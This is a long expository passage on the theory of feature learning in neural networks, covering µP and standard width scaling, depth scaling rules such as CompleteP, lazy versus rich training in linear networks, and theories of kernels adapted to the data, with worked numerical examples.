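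Suppose that only W is trained, with learning rate λ and an error of 1. One step changes the second hidden layer by about λnV and the output by about λn. With 10,000 neurons and a learning rate of 0.1, the output would change by 1,000. To keep that change near 1, the learning rate must be about 1/n, or 0.0001. But then the second hidden layer changes only by about V, whose entries are 0.01. The output is so sensitive to coordinated changes in this layer that a learning rate small enough to control the output is too small to change the features much.

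µP makes the output less sensitive. It divides the output by √n, which is 100 in this example. The gradient for W then becomes 100 times smaller, and the output responds 100 times less to any given change in the hidden layer. With a learning rate of 1, the output still changes by about 1, but so does each activation in the second hidden layer. µP also raises the effective learning rate of the first layer by a factor of n, because the gradient that reaches it would otherwise be too small. Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable choice in their family that lets every weight matrix contribute as much as possible.

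Feature learning requires the output to start at zero for every input in the infinite-width limit. As in the lazy case, the n terms of the output mostly cancel at the start, leaving about √n times the size of one term, while the changes from training add up to about n times the size of one. If the starting output were about 1, each output weight would have to be about 1/√n, and order-1 changes in n activations would move the output by √n. To prevent this, the output weights must be no larger than about 1/n, which makes the starting output at most about 1/√n, and this shrinks to zero as n grows. The infinitely wide network therefore no longer starts as a random draw from a Gaussian process, and Yang and Hu conclude that this limit is incompatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

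### Early tests on words and characters

In 2020, Yang and Hu tested their µP limit on two tasks that depend on reusing learned features. Word2Vec learns a list of numbers for each word from raw text, then uses these lists to answer analogy questions. Omniglot requires a network to recognize handwritten characters from a handful of examples. Yang and Hu computed the infinitely wide µP networks exactly, and on both tasks these did better than the NTK and finite networks. The finite networks approached the infinite ones as width increased. When plotted, the word lists for US cities and states formed two separate groups under µP but were scattered essentially at random under the NTK.

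The NTK's failure on Word2Vec follows from the theory. Reusing a pretrained network in this way means keeping its last hidden layer and training a new output layer on top, so the result depends only on the similarities between inputs in that hidden layer. In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves those similarities at their random starting values, so it has no effect. These experiments confirmed that a kernel limit cannot describe pretraining. They are weaker evidence about how networks learn in general, because the exact calculations used linear networks with one hidden layer.

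### Why standard networks can still learn features

Many large models still use the standard parametrization, and they clearly learn features. Finite width explains part of this, since the theorem covers only the infinite-width limit. But practitioners find that the best learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n as the width n grows, often at about 1/√n. According to the theory, training should diverge under that scaling.

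*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) traces the discrepancy to the loss function. With squared error, the training signal is the output minus the label, so if the output grows with width, the signal grows too and training diverges. Classifiers and language models use cross-entropy, which converts the outputs into probabilities. The training signal is then a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 however large the outputs become.

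In the linear example, a learning rate of 1/√n, or 0.01, changes the output by 100 and each activation in the second hidden layer by about 1. Haas and colleagues prove that this scaling has a usable limit under cross-entropy. The outputs grow without bound, but the activations and the loss remain stable. At infinite width, every hidden layer after the first learns features, while the first layer's changes vanish. Yang and Hu's theorem excludes this case because they count growing outputs as unstable.

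Haas and colleagues checked the explanation on fully connected networks up to 16,384 neurons wide and on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Under plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate fell with width n as the theory predicts, at about 1/√n with cross-entropy and, in the fully connected networks, at about 1/n with squared error. They also predicted that cross-entropy would have a large advantage over squared error in standard networks and a much smaller one under µP, where both losses train stably. Their results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 agreed. The loss function is therefore part of the scaling choice. Standard networks become kernels at large width with squared error, but with cross-entropy, whether they do also depends on the learning rate.

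### Adding depth

Very deep networks raise the same question again. Most of them are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running state h instead of replacing it. Transformers, the networks used for language models, are built this way. With L blocks,

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where F_ℓ is the function that block ℓ computes and α is a number that the designer chooses. The two main candidates are α = 1/2, which divides each block's output by the square root of the depth, and α = 1, which divides it by the depth.

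With 100 blocks and α = 1/2, each block initially adds a random contribution of about 0.1. These contributions partly cancel, so they sum to about √100 × 0.1 = 1. With α = 1, each contribution is about 0.01 and they sum to only about 0.1. During training, the blocks' changes reinforce one another, so for either value of α, each block needs to shift the state by only about 0.01 for the features to change by about 1 in total. As depth goes to infinity, the state changes smoothly from block to block if α = 1 and follows a partly random path if α = 1/2. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

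In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for α = 1 because α = 1/2 makes each block lazy. With α = 1/2 and 100 blocks, the network multiplies each block's output by 0.1, so that output must change by 0.1 to shift the state by 0.01. If the block multiplies its input by two weights in turn, each weight moves by about 0.1. The product of the two movements is 0.01, a tenth of the change that a linear approximation captures. With 10,000 blocks, it would be a hundredth. With α = 1, each weight has to move by about 1 at any depth, and the product of the movements is as large as the linear terms. Under α = 1/2, the network's features can therefore change substantially even though each block behaves more like its own linearization as depth grows.

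Dey and colleagues call the α = 1 rule, together with matching rules for the optimizer, CompleteP. They tested it on transformers trained to predict text. CompleteP was the only rule they tried for which the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. They then trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode words, in the best shape they found and in a much deeper, narrower one:

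| Scaling rule | Loss, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers | Average test accuracy, 32 layers | Average test accuracy, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µP, no depth scaling | 2.302 | 2.386 | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| α = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 54.3% | 50.1% |
| α = 1 (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 55.2% | 54.3% |

CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than µP to reach the same loss at 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179 layers. *Transfer Paramatters* extends the method to changes in batch size and training length.

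These results make a good practical case for α = 1, but they don't isolate the effect of lazy blocks. Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate on two-layer models and used it for the deep ones. They attribute the growing gap between µP and CompleteP to that learning rate becoming less suitable for µP as depth increases. Tuning every rule separately at 179 layers would show how much of the advantage comes from the features. Dey and colleagues present the argument about lazy blocks as "one possible intuition" for the result.

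### What happens at infinite depth

Scaling by 1/depth gives the simpler limit. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that under this scaling a residual network of infinite depth trains as if it were infinitely wide too, whatever its actual width. Neighbouring blocks receive almost the same state and each adds a tiny amount, so the sum over many blocks acts as an average over many neurons. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, let the size of the state grow as well. If t is the position in the network, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, the state obeys

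dh/dt = average of v(t)φ(u(t)·h) over the neurons at position t.

This is again the mean-field average, with a separate distribution of neurons at each depth. Training is ordinary gradient descent on these distributions, starting from Gaussian weights. For L blocks of M neurons each and a state of D numbers, the error in this description includes terms of about 1/L and √(D/(LM)). With 100 blocks and with M and D both 1,000, these terms are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

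The 1/√depth limit is harder to analyse because the random starting weights continue to matter. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, examine one obstacle, which is that gradient descent sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the activations forwards, so the activations and gradients depend on each other. At the start of training this dependence disappears as the width grows, but after even one training step some of it remains at infinite width. In a network of L blocks, its effect in each block is only about 1/L², compared with 1/L for learning itself, so its total effect is about 1/L and vanishes with depth.

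Yao and colleagues use this result to derive equations for how the features and gradients evolve, and prove that networks converge to them as width and then depth go to infinity. The proof assumes that the number of training steps is fixed and that the features for different examples don't become redundant. It covers only blocks with a single weight matrix. Such a block is linear in its own weights at any depth, so the theorem cannot settle the dispute over lazy blocks in transformers, whose blocks contain several matrices.

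### Which features do the networks learn?

All of these scaling rules control how far features move, but a critic can object that they don't explain which features a network learns. Some of the rules' developers agree. Karkada notes that the calculation controls only the size of the changes, and that future work needs to address their quality. Chaintron and colleagues prefer the term "maximal local updates" partly because it "makes no claim on the quality of the learned features".

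The reply is that the same limits also provide equations for which features the network learns from given data. In the mean-field network, the first training step changes a neuron's hidden weights u in proportion to its output weight v times the average of yφ′(u·x)x over the training examples. If φ is linear, the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the first coordinate, this average is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the others. The hidden weights therefore change only along the coordinate that determines the label. With 10,000 examples and shuffled labels, the average is instead about 0.01 for every coordinate, with a random sign. The equations thus correctly predict a useful feature with the original labels and noise with the shuffled ones, even though the scaling is the same.

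The equations of Yao and colleagues give a similar account of deep networks. At each depth, the learned part of the state is a sum over past training steps. Each step contributes its gradient at that depth, multiplied by the error at that step and by the similarity between the activations at that step and the current ones. Earlier examples therefore most affect how the network processes a new input when it already treats the two as similar, and training changes those similarities.

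This reply is correct but incomplete, because having equations that determine the features is not the same as understanding the features. In most feature-learning limits the equations involve the whole history of training, which Chaintron and colleagues say makes them hard to analyse. Their own version for the 1/depth limit avoids this problem, and they use it to prove that the loss changes smoothly with the weights, but they do not derive which features appear. The features also depend on the data, and Karkada points out that the structure of natural data is poorly understood. Researchers can simulate the equations on photographs or text, but so far they have predicted the features in advance only for much simpler targets and inputs.

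## How starting weights decide which features appear first

When a network's training equations have an exact solution, theorists can predict which features it learns and when. Most networks with known exact solutions are linear. A deep linear network can represent only the functions that a single linear layer can, but its training still includes plateaus, sudden drops in the loss, and both lazy and rich behaviour.

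### A product of two weights

The smallest case has one input number, one hidden neuron and two weights, a and b, so the output is abx. Suppose the product u = ab must reach a value s to fit the data. This strength s measures how much the output depends on the input. In suitable units of time, gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − u), db/dt = a(s − u).

Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other. If they start equal, they stay equal, and

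du/dt = 2u(s − u).

A small u barely grows at first because its growth rate is proportional to its size. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, it reaches s/2 at t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, this happens at t = 1.04 for s = 4 and t = 3.45 for s = 1. When the stronger product is halfway to its final value, the weaker one has only reached 0.008, so a network that trains both at once appears to learn the stronger one first and then the weaker one.

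If a instead starts at 10 and b at 0.0001, the product is again 0.001, but a hardly moves because b is so small, and du/dt is about 100(s − u). Both strengths reach their halfway points at about t = 0.007, as they would with a fixed kernel. The NTK for the input x = 1 is a² + b², which rises only from 100 to 100.3 when s is 4, compared with a rise from 0.002 to 8 from the balanced start.

The difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training, because a² and b² always change at the same rate. If δ is this imbalance, then a² + b² = √(δ² + 4u²), and for any start

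du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²) (s − u).

When δ is much larger than u, the square root is nearly constant and both strengths are learned at the same rate. With u starting at 0.001, the equation gives these halfway times:

| Imbalance δ | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |

### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the same equation describes much larger linear networks. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each linking one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode follows the two-weight equation independently of the others.

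For example, suppose a network must list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each given as a separate input. Both animals can move and both plants have roots. Each item also has one unique property: the canary sings, the salmon has scales, the oak has acorns and the rose has thorns. The modes that separate animals from plants have strength √3, or about 1.73, and those that separate the two animals or the two plants have strength 1. From a balanced start of 0.001, the network is halfway to distinguishing animals from plants at t = 2.15, and the canary from the salmon at t = 3.45.

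Saxe and colleagues tested the theory on a larger version with 32 items and 1,000 properties generated from a five-level tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights closely followed the predicted curves, although their modes could compete. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. The review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work that used deep linear networks to reproduce patterns in infants' development, including the gradual separation of broad categories into narrower ones.

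More layers lengthen the plateau. For a product of D equal weights,

du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u).

With three weights instead of two and the same starting product of 0.001, the halfway time rises to 2.37 for strength 4 and to 9.15 for strength 1.

### Layers of unequal size

With more than one input number, it also matters which layer has the larger weights. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the case of one hidden neuron with a list of input weights w and one output weight a, so that the output is a(w·x). Let β be the list of weights that fits the data, μ = a‖w‖ the size of the network's current weights, and c the cosine of the angle between w and β. If both layers have a learning rate of 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance,

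dμ/dt = √(δ² + 4μ²) (c‖β‖ − μ), with δ = a² − ‖w‖².

A large positive δ means the output weight is much larger than the input weights. The small input weights quickly turn towards β, and then the gap between μ and ‖β‖ shrinks roughly as exp(−δt). The NTK barely changes because the large output weight dominates it.

When δ is large and negative, the output weight quickly reaches the value that fits best for the current direction of the input weights w. Then w turns towards β at a speed proportional to 1/|δ|. If ‖β‖ is 1, δ is −100 and the cosine of the angle between w and β starts at 0.1, the first phase takes a few hundredths of a time unit, and raising the cosine to 0.9 takes about 300 time units. A network that looks lazy early in training can therefore still learn features much later.

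*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the exact solution to linear networks with two weight matrices and many outputs. It assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and a single imbalance λ shared by all hidden neurons. If the starting weights also line up with the modes, each mode follows its own S-shaped learning curve when λ = 0. As λ becomes very large, whether positive or negative, every mode completes the same fraction of its learning, 1 − exp(−|λ|t), by time t.

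In the second case, the NTK does not reflect everything the network learns. Dominé and colleagues show that the layer with small weights takes on the task's structure but contributes little to the NTK, while the layer with large weights stays almost unrelated to the task. They trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new property of one item while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The larger the output weights were relative to the input weights, the better the networks extended the property to related items. A network with a nearly constant NTK can therefore learn a hidden layer that is useful for a new task, whereas pretraining has no effect in Yang and Hu's infinite-width kernel limit.

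Nonlinear networks can respond to imbalance in the opposite way. A ReLU neuron is active only for inputs on one side of a boundary, and the direction of its input weights sets that boundary. When these weights are small, a small change can turn them a long way, which changes which inputs activate the neuron and so changes the NTK. Kunin and colleagues found that large output weights and small input weights speed up feature learning instead of suppressing it. When they trained wide ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one on 100-dimensional inputs, networks with this imbalance and a small overall scale had the lowest test error.

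They also varied the starting size of the first layer in larger networks. Smaller starting weights made the filters of image networks more like edge detectors. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reducing the starting size of fewer than 6% of the weights made the network generalize much sooner after it had memorized its training data. These experiments support the idea that early layers should learn quickly, but the theory covers only nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

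### Small starts and sparse solutions

Starting weights can affect what a network learns as well as when. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study this in a diagonal network, which has a separate pair of weights, pᵢ and mᵢ, for each input coordinate. The output is

f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with βᵢ = pᵢ² − mᵢ².

All the weights start at α, so the output starts at zero. If there are fewer training examples than coordinates, many choices of β fit the data exactly. Woodworth and colleagues prove that when gradient descent with very small steps reaches an exact fit, it is the one with the smallest value of

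Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α favours a small sum of squares, as kernel regression does here. For large z, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log|z|, so a very small α favours a small sum of absolute values, which usually leaves few nonzero coefficients.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with label 2. Any β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits it. Among these, the β that minimizes Q is (0.39, 0.80) for α = 1, (0.10, 0.95) for α = 0.1 and (0.01, 0.995) for α = 0.01. Each weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, its input coordinate and the remaining error. When the weights start small, β₂ removes nearly all the error before β₁ has grown much.

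This preference reduces the number of examples needed when few coordinates matter. For independent Gaussian inputs with r relevant coordinates out of d, Woodworth and colleagues say that about r log d examples are enough with very small starting weights, while large starting weights require about d. With 5 relevant coordinates out of 10,000, small weights need about 46 examples and large weights about 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

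To get close to the sparse limit, α may have to be exponentially small. In deeper diagonal networks, with three or more weights multiplied together, it only has to be polynomially small. Gradient descent also takes longer to move away from zero when α is smaller. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest starting weights that still give good predictions.

Two later papers qualify the role of α. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) examines diagonal networks in which the two weights that are multiplied together can start at different sizes. The regime then depends on the sum of their squares, so a tiny starting product does not guarantee rich training. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that, in classification, diagonal networks reach the rich solution even from arbitrarily large starting weights if training continues indefinitely. If training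 stops earlier, the network may still be close to the kernel solution.

### Plateaus and sudden drops in nonlinear networks

*Alternating Gradient Flows* gives a similar account of networks with one hidden layer, including nonlinear ones, when all their weights start near zero. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output. Dormant neurons train independently, because neurons influence one another only through the remaining error r(x), the label minus the network's current output.

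The theory uses a neuron's utility to predict how soon it will grow. Utility is the average over inputs of the neuron's output times r(x), with its weights scaled to a total length of 1. A dormant neuron first turns in a direction that increases its utility, then grows. In the simplest case, its size ρ follows dρ/dt = 2Uρ, where U is the utility. If U is constant, a neuron that starts at size ρ₀ reaches size 1 at t = ln(1/ρ₀)/(2U), so doubling the utility halves the time.

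The first neuron to reach size 1 becomes active, and the loss drops as the active neurons adjust to fit the data together. This changes r(x), which changes the dormant neurons' utilities, and the process repeats. The method predicts the order and timing of the drops and the loss after each one. *Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that these predictions match gradient descent with very small steps in diagonal linear networks, in the limit of vanishing starting weights. For fully connected linear networks, the match is a conjecture supported by simulations.

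The main nonlinear test is addition modulo 20, where 15 + 8 gives 3. The network represents each number by shifting a fixed pattern of 20 values by that many places. Given the patterns for two numbers, it must produce the pattern for their sum. The fixed pattern combines three cosine waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network's 18 neurons square their inputs.

According to the theory, the maximum utility a wave offers dormant neurons is proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so each wave offers eight times as much as the next weaker one. The predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. In the experiment, the network learned the waves in the predicted order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched its training. The same approach predicts the order in which simplified attention networks learn to use the main directions of variation in their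 inputs.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* acknowledges that many real loss curves have no visible steps. A smooth curve might be the sum of many small drops, but the individual drops would be hard to see in large networks, which makes the theory harder to test on them.

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculate how long the first plateau lasts in deeper nonlinear networks. They assume a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh, and give the first r layers starting weights of size ε and the other layers ordinary-sized weights. For r = 1, the plateau's length does not depend on ε. For r = 2 it grows as log(1/ε), and for r of 3 or more as 1/ε^(r−2). Making ε ten times smaller lengthens the plateau tenfold when r is 3 and a hundredfold when r is 4. Simulations closely matched these predictions.

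The same theory shows that separate features do not always appear one at a time. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so at first the network responds only to the linear part of the target. If the output is a single number, this part varies along only one input direction. For the label 2tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), with independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, the network first learns the combination 2x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁ and then x₂. Rawal and DeWeese prove this only for the first escape from the plateau near zero, and only for targets with a linear part.

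### Order without hierarchy

One way to test whether features learned in sequence also form a hierarchy is to remove the earlier feature. In a hierarchy, the later feature should then become harder to learn.

If "can move" and "has roots" were removed from the data in the example with the four living things, the stronger modes would disappear, but the network would still be halfway to telling the canary from the salmon at t = 3.45, because that mode's equation contains only its own strength. The network learns the levels of the data's hierarchy in order, but it does not use the broad distinction to learn the narrow one.

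In the diagonal network, the earlier feature limits the growth of the later one. With α = 0.01 and the example x = (1, 2), the first coefficient reaches only 0.01, whereas without the second coordinate it would have to reach 2 to fit the label.

The modular addition network also learns its waves in order, but its hidden neurons all receive the original input, so none of them can use another's output to build a more complex wave. Learning one feature can still help a network with one hidden layer learn a later one. For staircase targets such as x₁ + x₁x₂, learning x₁ makes the product easier to find.

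## The view that networks learn their own kernel

Gradient descent always changes a network's output according to its current NTK, and training is lazy when that NTK hardly changes. Some theorists therefore take a middle position, arguing that a trained network still predicts as a kernel method does, but with a kernel that training has adapted to the data.

### The kernel at the end of training

One version of this claim covers every network but explains little. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, cite an argument by Domingos that any model trained by gradient descent performs regression with a "path kernel", which accumulates the NTK over training. The coefficients in Domingos's formula do not depend only on the training data, as they would in ordinary kernel regression. A stronger claim is that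 the NTK at the end of training alone reproduces the network.

That claim is true under weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight at a rate λ. The weights θ stop moving when the shrinkage balances the pull of the data:

λθ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) g(xᵢ),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output at the final weights. Taking the inner product of both sides with g(x) turns the right-hand side into a sum of NTK values. In a ReLU network with κ layers of weights and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ, and calculus then gives θ·g(x) = κf(x). The result is

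f(x) = (1/λκ) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ),

which is kernel regression with the final NTK and a penalty of λκ on large coefficients.

Lauditi and colleagues checked this on a network with 5,000 hidden neurons and 300 photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes. Kernel regression with the final NTK closely matched the network's test predictions when training used weight decay, but not otherwise, because without weight decay the random starting weights still influenced the final function. The formula also requires the NTK of a trained network, so it cannot predict what training will produce.

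### Kernels that evolve with the predictions

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives equations for how the kernel evolves in infinitely wide networks. It uses a scaling equivalent to µP, with a constant γ₀ that sets the strength of feature learning. At γ₀ = 0 the kernel never changes. The method, dynamical mean-field theory, extends the earlier mean-field description to deep networks.

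For each layer, the theory follows two tables of similarities. Φ compares the activations for two inputs, and G compares the gradients that training sends back to the layer. The NTK is the sum over layers of one layer's Φ times the next layer's G. In a network with one hidden layer, the total input to a neuron for training example i at time t is

hᵢ(t) = hᵢ(0) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ eⱼ(s) (xᵢ·xⱼ/d) gⱼ(s) ds,

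where eⱼ is the remaining error on example j, d is the number of input coordinates, and gⱼ is the neuron's output weight times the slope of its nonlinearity. Anyone who knows the errors can simulate a neuron, and the average over many neurons gives the tables, which in turn determine the errors. The numerical method guesses the tables, simulates a sample of neurons, recalculates the tables and repeats until they stop changing.

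A linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated training inputs needs no simulation. If y is the length of the list of labels and u is the length of the list of outputs,

du/dt = 2√(1 + γ₀²u²) (y − u).

This is the earlier two-weight equation with an imbalance of 2/γ₀ and a different unit of time, so increasing γ₀ has the same effect as starting with more balanced weights.

Suppose two training examples have labels +1 and −1, and each input has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the other. With γ₀ = 2, training raises each example's similarity to itself in the hidden layer from 1 to 2 and lowers the similarity between the two from 0 to −1. The labels have changed the kernel, but a new input with similarities 0.6 and 0.2 to the two examples still gets the same prediction. The original kernel gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Under the learned kernel, the similarities become 1.0 and −0.2 and the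 coefficients become ±1/3, which gives (1.0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. The predictions match because both kernels produce a linear function built from the two training inputs, and only one such function fits both labels. This constraint doesn't apply to nonlinear networks, whose predictions can change with the kernel.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers, using ten CIFAR-10 images. The predicted tables agreed almost perfectly with those of real networks at widths of about 500 and above. In a linear network with five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, the full theory followed training closely, while a fixed NTK and a calculation that kept only the first correction to it both failed. At a given γ₀, kernels changed more in deeper networks.

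The method is not fully rigorous, and it assumes that the numbers of examples and training steps stay fixed as the width grows. It also requires a lot of computation, because its tables have an entry for every pair of examples at every pair of times. With P examples and T steps, the computation grows as P³T³, which is about 10¹⁸ operations for 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps. Training a real network would take less computation unless its width were far above a million.

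Lauditi and colleagues simplified the problem by solving for the end of training. They compared the resulting adapted kernels with lazy ones on photographs of airplanes and automobiles. The adapted kernels had lower test loss when there was enough data, but over a narrow range of small training sets the lazy kernel did better because the adapted one overfitted. In a ReLU network with five hidden layers, the last layer's kernel aligned with the labels first as γ₀ increased, followed by those of earlier layers.

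Deep linear networks show a similar trend across layers. For a network with three hidden layers, the equations of Lauditi and colleagues imply that training multiplies similarity along the label direction by 1.38 in the first layer, 1.90 in the second and 2.63 in the third. These values are for uncorrelated inputs, negligible training noise, γ₀ = 1 and a label vector of unit length. Each layer stretches the same direction by the same factor, about 1.38, so the deeper kernels fit the task better without containing any new feature.

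### When the data only rescale the kernel

Bayesian theories describe which networks are probable given the data, without modelling the course of training. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) groups them into three approaches: small corrections to the Gaussian process, rescaling of its kernel, and adaptation of the kernel to the data. The size of the corrections depends on the amount of data divided by the width, so a network thousands of neurons wide can be far from the infinite-width limit if it is trained on thousands of examples.

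Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved the rescaling case exactly for linear networks with L hidden layers. They let the number of examples P and the width N grow together in a fixed ratio α = P/N, and consider networks that fit their labels exactly. The average prediction is the same as in the Gaussian-process limit. The variance, which measures how much predictions differ among the networks that fit the data, equals that of a model without hidden layers multiplied by uᴸ, where u solves

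1 − u/σ² = α(1 − r/uᴸ).

σ² sets the prior variance of the weights, and r measures how large the weights must be to compute the labels directly from the inputs. With one hidden layer, σ = 1 and twice as many neurons as examples, an easy task with r = 0.28 gives u = 0.7, and a hard one with r = 3 gives u = 1.5. At infinite width, u would be 1 for both. Finite width therefore reduces test error on the easy task and increases it on the hard one, although it doesn't change the average prediction.

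Li and Sompolinsky point out that a single number does not describe how learning changes the similarities inside the network. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the empirical kernel, which is the table of similarities a researcher would measure in a hidden layer, from the effective kernel, which predicts the outputs. The two kernels coincide only in the Gaussian-process limit.

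Baglioni and colleagues extend rescaling to deep nonlinear networks. They assume that each layer's similarities fluctuate like those of random Gaussian vectors, which leaves at most one number per layer to calculate. On handwritten digits, with 200 neurons per layer, the predictions matched sampled networks with an R² of 0.993 for training error and 0.999 for test error. The match worsened when depth and the number of examples were both large. In convolutional networks, the theory rescales the kernel locally, so the data can change the kernel's shape as well as its size.

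These theories disagree with the infinite-width ones about why feature learning helps. Baglioni and colleagues attribute better generalization under mean-field scaling mainly to lower variance, with little change in the average prediction. Lauditi and colleagues find that the lazy limit describes the predictions of rich networks poorly. They disagree partly because Lauditi and colleagues take a different limit, keeping the number of examples fixed as the width grows. The assumption about fluctuations may also contribute, because a theory with one number per layer cannot represent a kernel that favours new directions.

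### When the data change its directions

In theories of kernel adaptation, the data change which inputs count as similar. For a linear network with one hidden layer, mean-field scaling and negligible noise, the equations of Lauditi and colleagues reduce to

Φ⁻¹ = Φ₀⁻¹ − γ₀²ccᵀ, with c = Φ⁻¹y,

where Φ₀ is the table of similarities before training and Φ the one after it. The list c contains the coefficients that kernel regression with the new kernel would use. The kernel determines the coefficients and the coefficients determine the kernel, so both must be found together. In the example with two uncorrelated inputs and opposite labels, γ₀ = 1 gives coefficients of ±0.5. Each example's similarity to itself rises to 1.5, and the similarity between the two falls to −0.5. Multiplying the original table by a constant could never make that zero negative.

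*Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021) similarly describes nonlinear networks as Gaussian processes with adapted kernels, and tests this description on a three-layer network and on convolutional networks, including one trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that scaling down only the output makes the kernels of all layers adapt more, because it increases the error signal reaching them.

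In *From Kernels to Features*, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) connect rescaling with adaptation in one theory that covers both standard and mean-field scaling. They find that adaptation reduces to an effective rescaling for a linear network's average output, much as both kernels in the earlier example predicted 0.4. The directional changes still contain information about what the network has learned that rescaling alone does not capture.

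A theory can identify the right directions and still underestimate how much learning them reduces a network's test error. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) study networks with 512 hidden neurons that learn sparse parity, in which the label depends on the product of a few ±1 coordinates. Their basic theory treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution shaped by the data. It predicts roughly how many examples the network needs before its weights begin to favour the relevant coordinates. Beyond that number, however, the test error of real networks falls much faster than the theory predicts.

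Göring and colleagues trace the gap to competition among neurons. Neurons that start slightly better aligned with the task receive larger updates, which align them further. As these neurons reduce the error, they weaken the training signal for the others, so a few neurons specialize while most stay near their starting state. Giving each input coordinate its own adjustable prior variance restores this effect to the theory, which then closely matches the networks' test error. Göring and colleagues also prove that the change removes a penalty in the basic theory that grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates.

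### How much data it takes to change the features

The equations for adapted kernels are usually too complicated to solve by hand. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, instead ask how rare a good network is before training. Let p be the probability that a random network's output already aligns with the target, k the average squared error of random networks, and κ the amount of noise that the model allows in the labels. Fitting P examples can increase the probability of aligned networks by a factor of at most about exp(Pk/2κ). They can become common only if this factor makes up for their rarity, so

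P ≳ −2κ log(p)/k.

With κ = k = 1 and p = e⁻⁵⁰, the network needs at least 100 examples.

It is hard to calculate p directly, so Rubin and colleagues estimate it by comparing ways in which a network could come to fit the target. A layer can remain lazy, amplify one direction of its kernel, or have some neurons specialize in a feature. The cheapest combination gives both the predicted number of examples and the kind of feature learning to expect. They apply the method to networks with two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂ and a cubic target of the same form as x₁³ − 3x₁. With d = 100 input coordinates and N₂ = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, the estimates are:

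| Behaviour of the hidden layers | Scaling | N₁ = 100 | N₁ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lazy | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| First lazy, some second-layer neurons learn x₁ | √(N₂d) | 316 | 316 |
| Some first-layer neurons learn x₁, all second-layer neurons weakly learn the target | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | 215 | 464 |

The lazy estimate agrees with the earlier limit for fixed rotation-invariant kernels. According to the other rows, widening the first layer should move the learning of x₁ from the first layer to the second, and experiments showed this shift. The two feature-learning estimates grow in proportion to d if both widths do, which the experiments supported. For a simple attention layer with a cubic target, the predicted number of examples grows as the square root of the input length, whereas for lazy learning it grows in proportion to the length.

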